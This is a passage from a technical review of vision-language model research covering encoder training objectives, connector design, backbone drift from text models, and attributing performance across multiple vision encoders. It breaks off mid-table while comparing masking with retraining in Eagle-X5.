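The best way to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training images is to train two encoders on the same images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs with the same architecture. The two encoders classified ImageNet pictures about equally well (65.8% and 66.4%). In LLaVA-1.5, they were also nearly equal on general questions (46.2 and 46.0) and reasoning (41.2 and 41.5), but CLIP led by 47.5 to 40.0 on reading text in images.

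Since the images were the same, this lead must come from something in the language-supervised training, most obviously the captions. The experiment was small, which the paper lists as a limitation. Equal scores can also mean that neither encoder is good enough for the task. On documents and charts, for example, both scored about 33% on multiple-choice questions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also replaced CLIP's loss function with SigLIP's, which lowered the average from 41.4 to 40.8. If that holds for larger encoders, SigLIP's advantage over CLIP in the 2024 studies probably comes from its data, size or resolution rather than its loss function.

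Fan and colleagues used 2 billion web images and followed Cambrian-1's training recipe and benchmarks, but with a newer backbone, Llama-3 8B. To test whether text in the training images explains the gap on charts, they trained one version of their self-supervised encoder, Web-DINO, on the full collection, another on only the images that contained text, and a third on only those with charts, tables or documents. Each encoder has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion examples, with images repeated where the collection was smaller.

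| Encoder | Share of the images | Overall | Charts and text | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 53.0 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| Web-DINO | 100% | 50.8 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| Web-DINO | 50.3% (any text) | 53.4 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| Web-DINO | 1.3% (charts and documents) | 53.7 | 40.4 | 56.2 |

When both were trained on identical images, CLIP led Web-DINO by 9.3 points on charts and text, so captions help. But Web-DINO overtook CLIP without any captions once the training images were mostly charts and documents. This at least partly supports Tong and colleagues' explanation: an encoder can learn features useful for reading from captions or from seeing enough text. CLIP might well improve too if trained on the filtered images, but the table doesn't include that result. The gap between the two kinds of encoder also shrinks with more data and larger encoders.

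The newest evidence suggests that the pretraining objective matters less if the encoder is trained further. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pretrained one encoder architecture with four objectives (one contrastive, one self-supervised and two based on captioning), using the same data and computation. They then trained each encoder further, together with a language backbone that started from random weights. When encoder pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of the total computation, all four did about as well as an encoder with no pretraining.

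This is consistent with the large gaps in Cambrian-1, because a frozen encoder can't make up for what its original training left out, while the encoders that Brown and colleagues tested could keep learning from a large number of captioned images. The 2024 rankings therefore apply mostly to encoders that were frozen or trained further only briefly, and shouldn't be read as a general ranking of training objectives.

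### A different architecture, with the rest fixed

The studies so far provide little evidence about architecture, because nearly all the encoders are vision transformers. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla compared vision transformers with VMamba, a *state-space* encoder. In a transformer, every patch can attend to every other. VMamba instead scans the grid of patches in four directions, updating a running summary as it goes, so the two-dimensional layout is built into the computation.

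In the matched comparison, every encoder was trained to classify the same ImageNet-1K images at 224 pixels, was kept frozen, and supplied 196 visual tokens. The smallest VMamba scored 39.2 on localization and 59.0 overall, while the smallest vision transformer scored 17.8 and 52.0. The two are similar in size (30 and 22 million parameters), so this is good evidence that architecture can affect how much spatial information reaches the backbone. However, the training procedures may differ, and VMamba was also the better ImageNet classifier (82.6% against 78.8%).

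But classification accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason. MaxViT-L, a hybrid of convolution and attention, reached 84.9% on ImageNet and only 10.8 on localization. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch across 210 VLMs, built by combining 70 encoders with three small language backbones. An encoder's classification accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the VLM's average score. A measure that also takes the language backbone into account correlated much more strongly, at 0.82 to 0.90. It checks whether images that lie close together in the encoder's feature space have captions that lie close together in the language model's.

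The connector can also change the ranking of encoders. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla investigated the "localization collapse" of some encoders tuned for object detection by giving the connector three layers instead of two. With two layers, the detection encoder ViTDet-L scored 24.6 on RefCOCO and the larger ViTDet-H scored 56.4. With three, they scored 65.7 and 69.4, which shrank the gap from 32 points to less than 4. ViTDet-L's features therefore already contained the spatial information, and most of the original gap came from how the encoders interacted with the connector.

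For two VMamba encoders, changing the input from 1333 × 800 pixels to 512 × 512 worked better than enlarging the connector. The smallest VMamba's RefCOCO score rose from 29.1 to 61.5. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla attribute this to the square shape, but the square images also have about a quarter as many pixels, and presumably about a quarter as many visual tokens. Testing non-square images with the same number of pixels as the square ones would distinguish the two explanations.

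### What an encoder swap can test inside the language backbone

Activation patching might reveal a process in a CLIP-based VLM, such as the handover from visual tokens to the last prompt token that Che and colleagues described. An experimenter could then retrain the VLM with SigLIP and with DINOv2, repeating the patching each time. If the process recurs with matching effects, it is a mechanism shared across the tested encoders. It might still be specific to Vicuna, since all these VLMs start from the same Vicuna weights. Testing that requires changing the language model, and a later study combines three encoders with three language models for this kind of internal comparison.

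A process that disappears with DINOv2 is harder to interpret. The difference may be specific to one checkpoint, and the experimenter needs repeated runs with each encoder to rule that out. DINOv2's features may also lack the information the task requires. A VLM that can't read text in images won't show a working text-reading mechanism, even if its backbone might read text with better input. It makes sense, then, to compare the models on questions both can answer. If the encoders have different patch grids, the same token positions cover different parts of the image, so attention knockout should block the same image region in each model.

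Before a released model family is used for such comparisons, its encoders need to be checked for changes across model sizes. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the encoders in several families. Qwen3-VL has a smaller SigLIP-2 encoder in its 2B and 4B models than in its larger ones, and InternVL3.5 switches from a 300-million-parameter encoder to a 6-billion-parameter one at its largest sizes. A difference between a small and a large model in these two families could come from either the encoder or the backbone. Gemma 3 has the same frozen SigLIP encoder at 4B, 12B and 27B, so a change of encoder can't explain differences between those models.

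The encoders that Fan and colleagues trained would allow a more specific test. CLIP and the Web-DINO trained on charts and documents have the same number of parameters and both support some text reading, but only CLIP learned from captions. If patching showed that the backbone reads text in the same way with both, the mechanism would seem to depend on the information in the features rather than on how the encoder learned it. If the backbone read text differently with each, the training objective or the filtered images could be the cause. The next step would be to train CLIP on the same filtered images.

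## Why Prismatic and Cambrian-1 disagree about training stages

LLaVA-1.5 trains its connector alone on captions before instruction tuning, and keeps its vision encoder frozen throughout. Prismatic VLMs and Cambrian-1 tested these two choices and reached opposite conclusions. Prismatic VLMs found that skipping the connector-only stage improved results (p = 0.0056) and reduced training compute by 20 to 25%, and that training the encoder made results worse (p = 0.0038). Cambrian-1 found that the connector-only stage helped, that using more data in it helped further, and that training the encoder was "widely beneficial".

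Both studies used Vicuna 7B and both tested the same CLIP encoder at 336 pixels. Much of the rest differed:

| | Prismatic | Cambrian-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Connector-only data | 558,000 short captions, or none | the same 558,000, or 1.2 million from another collection, or none |
| Instruction data | 665,000 examples | 737,000, with more diagrams, documents and charts |
| Batch size in instruction tuning | 128 | 512 |
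| Learning rate, backbone and connector | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, trainable encoder | 0.00002 (the only rate listed) | 0.00001 |
| Encoders in these tests | CLIP | up to 23 for the connector stage, 13 for encoder training |
| Benchmarks | 12, of which 4 require box coordinates | 16, none with box coordinates |

### The connector-only stage

In Prismatic, skipping this stage mainly improved localization. The four box-drawing scores rose by an average of 3.0 points at 7B and 2.8 at 13B. The other eight rose by an average of only 0.2 and 0.7, and TextVQA fell at both sizes. Cambrian-1 has no box-drawing benchmark, so the same gain could have occurred there without affecting any score.

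These are the Cambrian-1 results for CLIP:

| Connector-only examples | Encoder | Average | GQA | AI2D | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | frozen | 48.4 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 33.7 |
| 558,000 | frozen | 49.0 | 60.8 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| 1.2 million | frozen | 50.5 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 37.8 |
| 1.2 million | trainable | 52.9 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 47.7 |

Adding the 558,000 captions that Prismatic also used raised the average by 0.7 points, which could be noise between runs. The larger set added another 1.5 points, but its captions came from a different source, ShareGPT4V. Tong and colleagues conclude that more data helps, though better captions could explain the second gain equally well. For CLIP, the two studies therefore hardly conflict on this point.

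Some other encoders benefited greatly from the stage. With DFN-CLIP ViT-H, the average rose from 36.8 without it to 50.6 with 558,000 captions, and the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, rose from 2.7 to 29.8. The frozen encoder was the same in both runs, so its features already contained the text, but the VLM had not learned to use them without the stage. ConvNeXt-XXL gained almost 9 points. But the smaller SigLIP encoder lost 0.7, and an encoder trained on class labels got slightly worse with each increase in caption data.

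Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. A connector that skips the first stage has to learn everything during instruction tuning. One pass through Prismatic's data at batch size 128 takes about 5,200 weight updates, while one pass through Cambrian-1's at 512 takes about 1,440. Some connectors may need more updates than Cambrian-1's second stage provides. If so, a longer second stage would have the same effect as a separate first one.

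Prismatic compared CLIP with other encoders using one-stage training. Cambrian-1's results suggest this could have put some of those encoders at a disadvantage.

### Training the vision encoder

The disagreement about training the encoder is harder to explain away. Prismatic's largest drops were in localization, which Cambrian-1 didn't measure, but the two studies also disagree on benchmarks they share. With CLIP and two-stage training, making the encoder trainable lowered Prismatic's scores by 2.2 points on both GQA and AI2D, but raised Cambrian-1's by 1.5 points on GQA and 2.3 on AI2D.

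Prismatic's tables include all four combinations of the two choices at 7B:

| Stages | Encoder | RefCOCO | TextVQA | GQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | frozen | 64.1 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| Two | frozen | 60.5 | 46.4 | 62.3 | 54.4 |
| One | trainable | 42.6 | 38.3 | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| Two | trainable | 19.2 | 44.4 | 60.1 | 52.3 |

On RefCOCO, the connector-only stage lowered the score by 3.5 points with a frozen encoder and by 23.3 with a trainable one, an interaction of about −20 points. The interactions on the other three localization benchmarks were similar, between −14 and −17 points, but each score comes from a single run.

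The connector-only stage prevented most of the loss on TextVQA, but on RefCOCO the model with the pretrained connector did much worse. An untrained connector may send bad gradients back into the encoder and ruin its features, which would explain the TextVQA result but not the RefCOCO one.

A more promising explanation is that Prismatic changed its encoder more. Prismatic used the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate. If Cambrian-1 also used Adam, with a similar schedule, Prismatic's encoder could have moved about seven times as far, because it got 3.6 times as many updates at twice the learning rate. Small changes might adapt CLIP to the task, while large ones might destroy spatial detail that the instruction data can't restore. Prismatic suggests that the dataset might be too small or too uniform, or that learning to generate text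 might not preserve fine detail.

The instruction data could also matter. Cambrian-1's data has more charts and documents, and ChartQA gained nearly 10 points when the encoder became trainable. But the average for DFN-CLIP ViT-L slipped from 46.0 to 45.8, even though Tong and colleagues write that language-supervised encoders always benefit.

To find the cause, an experimenter could train CLIP-based models with every combination of optimizer settings (Prismatic's or Cambrian-1's), instruction set (likewise), and frozen or trainable encoder. That makes eight models, or 24 with three random seeds each, all trained on the same captions in the connector-only stage and tested on both benchmark suites. If training the encoder helps under Cambrian-1's optimizer settings and hurts under Prismatic's with either instruction set, the optimizer settings are the cause. If the result depends on the instruction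 set instead, the data are the cause. If RefCOCO scores collapse in all four frozen-trainable pairs while ChartQA scores improve, training the encoder improves one skill and harms another, and the choice of benchmarks produced much of the disagreement. A first step that requires no new training would be to run RefCOCO on Cambrian-1's existing frozen and trainable CLIP models.

### Measuring how far the language backbone moves

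Both studies train the language backbone during instruction tuning, so it drifts from the text model it started as. A mechanism in the tuned backbone may be *inherited* from the text model, *adapted* from something the text model did differently, or *new*. Two VLMs built on Vicuna might share a mechanism only because Vicuna had it. There are several ways to measure the drift, and they can give conflicting results.

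The simplest measure is weight distance, the size of W(VLM) − W(text) for each weight matrix. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two related models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a text-only version that had received further training. For the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, they measured the most that each change could stretch an input vector. In the later layers, the change in the VLM's query matrices was typically 4.4 times as large as in the text-only version's, and the change in its key matrices was 3.7 times as large.

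But the distance between a VLM's weights and its text model's is a poor measure of damage. When Choi and colleagues added random weight changes as large as Qwen2.5-VL's, instruction-following fell about six times as much as it had in Qwen2.5-VL. The direction of a change therefore matters a lot, and two VLMs equally far from their text model could have lost very different amounts of ability.

Representation similarity compares activations instead. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, used a measure called information imbalance. Suppose that A and B are two sets of activations for the same N prompts. For each prompt i, find its nearest neighbour in A, and let rᵢ be that neighbour's rank among i's neighbours in B. Then

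$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Δ is close to 0 if the neighbours match and about 1 if A and B are unrelated, since the average rank is then about N/2. Δ is directional, so it can show that A predicts B better than B predicts A.

Palacios and colleagues compared questions about images with the same questions about captions, before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, the two kinds of prompt had similar neighbours in the middle layers (8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and around 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B). They conclude that tuning mostly connects image features to abstractions the text model already had. To measure drift itself, one would compare the activations of the original and tuned backbones on identical text.

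They then trained only part of the backbone. Training layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 98.9% of full tuning's performance, while training all the other layers reached 93.7%. For OneVision, training layers 8 to 25 reached 100.4%, and training the rest reached 98.0%. Training the middle layers was therefore enough to roughly match full tuning, but in OneVision training the other layers worked almost as well. OneVision's encoder was also trainable, so it may have adapted to whichever backbone layers stayed fixed.

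### Reusing a text model's features and probes

A sparse autoencoder trained on the original text model provides a stricter test. Its features depend on particular directions in activation space, so if tuning had rotated all of those directions, the features should no longer be interpretable.

In an informal work-in-progress post, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took autoencoders trained on Gemma-2B, with 16,384 features each, and applied them to LLaVA-Gemma-2B, a VLM with a Gemma-2B backbone. They used images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and looked up what the most common features for each class had meant in text.

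At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research was among the top features for 88 of 100 dolphin images. At layer 0, the most common dolphin feature was about cooking recipes and server deployment, and it appeared in 30 images. Some matches at layer 12 were literal, such as a feature for cloud computing that came up for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds, as one might expect if the VLM had inherited an association with the word "cloud".

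Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder features. They report that it nearly matched the VLM's own vision encoder, which had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.85. A linear probe on the end-of-image token scored 0.48, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the autoencoder features came from all 576 image patches. Layer 10 worked better than layers 6 and 17.

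The feature descriptions are better evidence of inheritance than the classifier's score, because the encoder already separates the classes well and a large random dictionary might preserve enough of that information to classify images too. A control with a random dictionary would test this. It would also help to measure how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the VLM's activations on ordinary text, and to intervene on the dolphin feature to see whether the answer changes.

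Retrained probes measure something different, because a new probe can find the same information even after the direction encoding it has changed. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) used retrained probes to test whether visual training gives a backbone better visual representations of text. It mainly compared Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5, and Pixtral with Mistral NeMo 12B.

The task was to count rectangles and trapeziums from either a picture or the Python code that draws it. The code listed the edges in random order, so the model had to work out which edges belonged together. An answer counted as correct only if both totals were right. Both VLMs did far better with the picture. With the code, they did about as well as their text-only counterparts, whether or not they were given three worked examples or allowed to reason before answering.

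The VLMs also generally did no better than the text models when Singh and colleagues probed their activations. They trained linear probes at each layer to predict how many of each shape, from 0 to 8, the code described. They also trained projections to match the activations for each piece of code with DINOv2's features for the corresponding picture. Both methods worked better on the trained models than on a randomly initialised language model. The projections gave similar results with SigLIP features and with real photographs and captions.

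This is decent evidence that visual training added little visual structure to how these backbones represent text. The backbones may still have changed substantially, since retrained probes can't detect a rotation of the representations, and behaviour on one synthetic task can stay constant while other skills change.

The architecture can support the missing ability. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce, from code alone, the activations that the original produced from the picture. They gave it no counting instructions or answers, but it then counted shapes from code better than before. It improved even on drawings with up to eight shapes, although its training examples had at most four.

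### Text skills lost and gained

Other text skills do change. Choi and colleagues separated the language backbones from six VLMs and compared them with text-only reference models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions can be checked automatically, such as a minimum length or an exact phrase. A prompt is "lost" if only the reference model passed it and "gained" if only the VLM's backbone did.

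| VLM | Reference model | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43 | 33 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 56 | 27 | −5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83 | 40 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96 | 48 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91 | 39 | −9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 126 | 25 | −18.7 |

InternVL3.5 had a net loss of only 1.8 points, but its result changed on 76 prompts. The two VLMs compared with Qwen2.5 had similar losses despite coming from different developers, which suggests the backbone matters. The recipe probably matters too, since the two compared with Qwen3 differed by 3.5 points.

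Further training alone doesn't seem to explain the losses. The text-only relative of Qwen2.5 lost nothing on IFEval and gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3. But the two models had different amounts and kinds of training. For a closer comparison, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on visual and text-only data. The text-only run lost about 5 IFEval points, so text-only training can also lower scores.

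They attribute the damage to the *attention sink*, an early position in the sequence that absorbs much of the attention. Their measure of sink strength in the original text model had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the six losses, and the correlation was 0.88 in a larger set of 17 pairs. But the timing in the 3B visual run doesn't fit neatly with the sink causing the damage. Most of the IFEval loss came within the first 1,000 steps, before the sink weakened, and IFEval then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. Sink strength may therefore predict which backbones are vulnerable without causing the damage.

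Visual training may also improve text skills. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. Each model reads a list of facts about people, cities and foods, then has to find the city of the person who likes a certain food. The visual training may not be the cause of the higher score, because Qwen3-VL's training also included long documents.

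To isolate the effect, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer on a similar task with up to eight coloured shapes. After training on text alone, its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Image inputs take up more positions in the sequence, which might help with longer lists. The researchers tested that explanation by training on text with filler tokens, and accuracy reached only 57.5%.

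Activation patching showed that the text-trained model found items mostly by their position in the list, while the image-trained model relied more on matching their content. Released Qwen models showed a similar shift. However, the strategy in the small models also varied with the vision encoder and the random seed, so it is at least partly checkpoint-specific.

There is less evidence about refusals. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the text-only conversations, a VLM built on Llama-2 produced racist text. But base Llama-2 had no chat training to teach it refusals, so this shows that the VLM failed to acquire safeguards, not that it lost them. Comparing refusal rates for Vicuna and the Prismatic VLMs built on it, using the same text-only prompts, would directly measure any loss of refusals.

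### The untouched text model as a control

Suppose patching shows that a count moves from the visual tokens to the last prompt token in a tuned VLM. An experimenter can write a text version of the task and run matching interventions on the original text model and the VLM's backbone. If the count moves the same way in both, the VLM probably inherited the mechanism. If both can do the task but in different ways, as in Buzeta and colleagues' experiment, tuning has adapted the mechanism. If the mechanism appears only in the VLM, it may be new, or the text prompt may have failed to trigger it in the original model.

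Two-stage training offers a way to check this with real images. The connector-only stage leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so its final checkpoint, which one-stage models lack, is the original text model with a working visual input. Repeating the patching on this checkpoint and on the instruction-tuned model would show what the tuning changed in the backbone. Because instruction tuning also changes the connector, testing the later connector with the original backbone would help as well.

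The control has to be the exact model the builders started from, which for LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna v1.5. Singh and colleagues treat the Qwen2.5 models as a before-and-after pair, but Choi and colleagues caution that a released text model may not be the VLM's immediate predecessor. LLaVA-1.5 therefore has the cleaner control, but it got only 6% of the shape-counting pictures right, so there is little successful behaviour to explain on that task.

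Builders can also limit how far the backbone drifts by training it with low-rank adapters, as in Idefics2, which restrict the form of the weight changes. Freezing the backbone prevents drift. The connector-only stage might limit drift too, because without it the backbone starts adapting while the connector is still random, and so might move further from Vicuna. This could be tested on the released Prismatic models, without training anything new, by comparing weights, activations and text skills between matching one-stage and two-stage models.

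## Models with several vision encoders and which ones they rely on

Some VLMs have two or more vision encoders, and the connector combines their features before the language backbone processes them. Builders usually pair encoders with different strengths, such as SigLIP for reading text and DINOv2 for local detail. When such a model answers correctly, it isn't obvious which encoder supplied the information. Researchers have tested this by removing encoders, but the results depend heavily on how they remove them.

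### Two ways to combine encoders

The simpler way is to join features patch by patch. If two encoders divide an image into the same grid, the builder concatenates their vectors for each patch and passes the result to the connector. The number of visual tokens stays the same, and only the connector's input gets wider. If the grids differ, the builder first has to resample the features to a common grid. Tong and colleagues resampled all their encoders' features to 576 positions, and they warn that this can lose detail from high-resolution encoders.

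To avoid that loss, they designed a connector called the Spatial Vision Aggregator (SVA). It has a square grid of queries, and each query attends only to the matching region of every encoder's feature map. If an encoder's map is m times as fine as the query grid in each direction, that region contains m² feature vectors. For the query q at row i and column j, the output is

$$q^*_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_{i,j}\,[k_{i,j,1},\dots,k_{i,j,N}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{C}}\right)[v_{i,j,1},\dots,v_{i,j,N}]$$

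where N is the number of encoders and C is the length of the vectors. The keys k and values v come from each encoder's features in the region, through weight matrices specific to that encoder. The softmax turns the matches between query and keys into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Because the weights cover all the encoders together, the SVA can draw mostly on one encoder in one part of the image and on another elsewhere. The full version repeats this attention at every third layer of the language backbone.

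Tong and colleagues compared the SVA with joining and with a resampler, whose queries attend to the whole image instead of matching regions. Each model had Vicuna 7B and the same four encoders:

| Connector | Charts and text | Vision-centric | General | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 50.1 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 48.9 |
| Resampler | 27.1 | 42.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| SVA, no attention inside the backbone | 55.2 | 52.6 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
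| Full SVA | 55.5 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 49.7 |

The resampler's low score on charts and text suggests that matching queries to regions matters a lot. The attention inside the backbone seems to matter less, although the last two rows also differ in the number of query groups (three versus one). In a separate test with two encoders, adding the backbone attention raised the charts-and-text score from 52.4 to 53.3.

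*Eagle* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found little advantage in elaborate connectors. With CLIP and ConvNeXt, joining the two encoders' features scored 681.5 on the paper's 1,000-point scale, while three methods that inject one encoder's features into the other's scored between 672.5 and 678.7. This comparison did not include Cambrian-1's connector, the SVA. Eagle's five-encoder model, which joins features, beat Cambrian-1 by 77.0 to 71.3 on charts and text, with the same training data and a Llama-3 8B backbone. But it also has different encoders and an extra training stage, so this doesn't show that joining is the better connector.

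### Which pairs help

Karamcheti and colleagues found that joining DINOv2 to SigLIP improved results (p = 0.0016), with gains of 5 to 10% on localization and the challenge sets. Joining DINOv2 to CLIP gave no reliable improvement (p = 0.37) and hurt performance on TextVQA in particular. Concluding that DINOv2 works with SigLIP but not with CLIP would require a test of the interaction over several training runs, because one effect can pass a significance test and another fail it without the two being reliably different.

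The benefit of pairing encoders can also depend on the connector. When Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla joined DINOv2 and SigLIP at 224 pixels, the model averaged 17.9 on localization with the default connector and 53.6 with a stronger one. At 384 pixels, the scores were 15.4 and 64.4. Karamcheti and colleagues did not see such low localization scores, though they describe their connector as the usual two-layer network with a wider input. The released code is worth checking to see whether their fused models have the same connector depth as the single-encoder ones. If the depths differ, the connector is a confound in the SigLIP result.

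The reasons for pairing encoders have changed somewhat since 2024. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) points out that the strengths of the two kinds of encoder now overlap, because SigLIP 2 has better local features than its predecessor and dino.txt aligns DINOv2's features with text. Model builders still combine the two, as *CoME-VL* (2026) does for pointing, counting and drawing boxes.

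### An average that doesn't move

Tong and colleagues trained seven models with joined encoders. These are five of them, where ConvNeXt is the XXL version:

| Encoders | Average of 16 benchmarks | ChartQA | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 51.61 | 43.00 | 55.52 | 53.58 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt | 54.53 | 50.64 | 58.83 | 56.58 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt + DINOv2 | 54.52 | 48.20 | 55.74 | 60.33 |
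| CLIP + ConvNeXt | 54.45 | 51.32 | 56.32 | 59.08 |
| All four | 54.74 | 50.24 | 58.54 | 60.42 |

Adding an encoder can change what a model is good at with almost no change in its average score. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt changed the average by only 0.01 points, but it raised the 3D score, for judging depth and distance, by 3.75 points. The 2D score, for counting and relative position, fell by 3.09, and ChartQA fell by 2.44. Smaller changes on the other benchmarks offset the remaining difference.

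The table gives only weak evidence that DINOv2 supplies depth information. Each 3D score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of 3.75 points is a little under two standard errors if the errors are independent. CLIP and ConvNeXt also reached 59.08 without DINOv2, and the model that included SigLIP, DINOv2 and a smaller ConvNeXt scored only 54.33.

Adding an encoder did not always improve scores in Tong and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it consistently improves performance and that DINOv2 helps even with reading text. SigLIP alone averaged 53.1, more than SigLIP with DINOv2, but the pair may have lost some detail in resampling. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt lowered three of the four charts-and-text scores.

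An encoder's contribution also depends on which other encoders the model has. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, adding DINOv2 to CLIP and ConvNeXt raised the average score by 3.9 points (out of 1,000). Adding it lowered the average by 2.7 points when the model also had EVA-02, an encoder trained for object detection, and by 10.3 points when the model had their best five encoders. They trained each combination separately, so a single figure for DINOv2's contribution would have little meaning.

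### Masking encoders in a trained model

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, took a cheaper approach. They masked encoders in finished models by replacing their output with zeros, and tried every combination. Their *conditional utilization rate* for an encoder E is the share of accuracy lost when only E is masked:

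$$u(E)=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{all encoders})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{all except }E)}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{all encoders})}$$

A value near zero counts as redundancy, and a negative value means the model does better without E. The *information gap* is the highest u in a model minus the lowest.

Here are the scores for the three released Cambrian-1 models, averaged over the four benchmark groups:

| Masked | 3B | 8B | 13B |
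|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.1 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| CLIP | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| SigLIP | 61.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| DINOv2 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 47.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| All four | 32.4 | 27.5 | 30.2 |

Masking SigLIP lowers scores least at every model size, while masking ConvNeXt lowers them sharply. Most of the ConvNeXt drop is in charts and text, where the 8B model fell from 70.1 to 17.5, a utilization rate of 75%. The 3B and 13B models fell about as far. All three models therefore rely on ConvNeXt, but the cause could be image size, since ConvNeXt receives 1024-pixel images and the other encoders receive images of 336 to 518 pixels.

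Masking SigLIP improves performance only in the 8B model. Nearly all of the gain comes from vision-centric tasks, where the score rose from 56.7 to 65.8, and Wang and colleagues infer that SigLIP introduces conflicting signals. However, 56.7 is oddly low, given that the 3B model scored 64.6 and the 13B model 65.2, and masking SigLIP slightly lowered the vision-centric score in both of those models. Something seems to be wrong with the 8B model or its evaluation, and masking SigLIP happens to avoid the problem.

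Wang and colleagues also report that the information gap grows with model size, from 22.4% to 26.2% to 27.8%, and interpret this as larger models having more redundancy. But the models differ in more than size, since the 8B model has a Llama-3 backbone and the 13B model has Vicuna. The gap is also a poor measure of redundancy. If a model had two identical encoders and needed only one of them, both would have a rate of zero, so the gap would be zero too. DeepSeek-VL, which has two encoders, has a gap of only 1.2%, but masking either encoder lowers its score by about a fifth.

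### Averaging over all the combinations

Masking one encoder at a time misses encoders that can replace each other. In Cambrian-1 8B, masking CLIP costs 1.9 points and masking SigLIP gains 2.3, but masking both costs 6.4. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging an encoder's contribution over every set of other encoders it could join. With n encoders, and v(S) for the score when only the set S is active, the value for encoder e is

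$$\phi_e=\sum_{S\not\ni e}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{e\})-v(S)\big]$$

The 16 scores that Wang and colleagues report for the 8B model are enough to calculate these values exactly:

| Encoder | Cost of masking it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 15.2 | 21.5 |
| CLIP | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP | −2.3 | 5.9 |
| DINOv2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 35.5, the difference between the full model's score and its score with everything masked. SigLIP now looks about as useful as CLIP because it helps a lot when few other encoders are active. It is debatable whether this makes SigLIP important to the full model, which never runs with SigLIP alone. Averaging also gives considerable weight to the most heavily masked combinations, which are the least like anything in the model's training.

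### What zeros do to the model

When an encoder is masked, its output is replaced with zeros, which a backbone trained with four working encoders never received in training. The score may fall because information is missing or because the unfamiliar input disrupts the rest of the computation. One of Wang and colleagues' results is hard to explain by missing information. A four-encoder Eagle model averaged 19.6 with only EVA-02 masked and 28.9 with all four encoders masked, even though it had far more information in the first case.

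The values used to replace an encoder's features also affect the result. When Wang and colleagues kept only EVA-02 in the same model and replaced the other encoders' features with zeros, its TextVQA score fell from 66.3 to 10.7. When they used the mean of those features instead, the score was 66.0. The first result suggests that EVA-02 can't support reading without the other encoders, while the second suggests that it hardly needs them.

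They take the second result as further evidence of redundancy, which is reasonable if the mean carries no information about the image. A mean calculated separately for each image would carry some. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) introduced the utilization rate for models that combine different kinds of input. It avoids this problem by using an average over the whole training set.

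### Retraining without the encoder

Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, trained a separate model for each of the 31 possible combinations of the five encoders in Eagle-X5, at a cost of about 20,000 GPU-hours. The drops below compare their results with Wang and colleagues' masking of the released Eagle-X5:

| Encoder removed | Drop when masked | Drop when retrained |
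|---|---|---|
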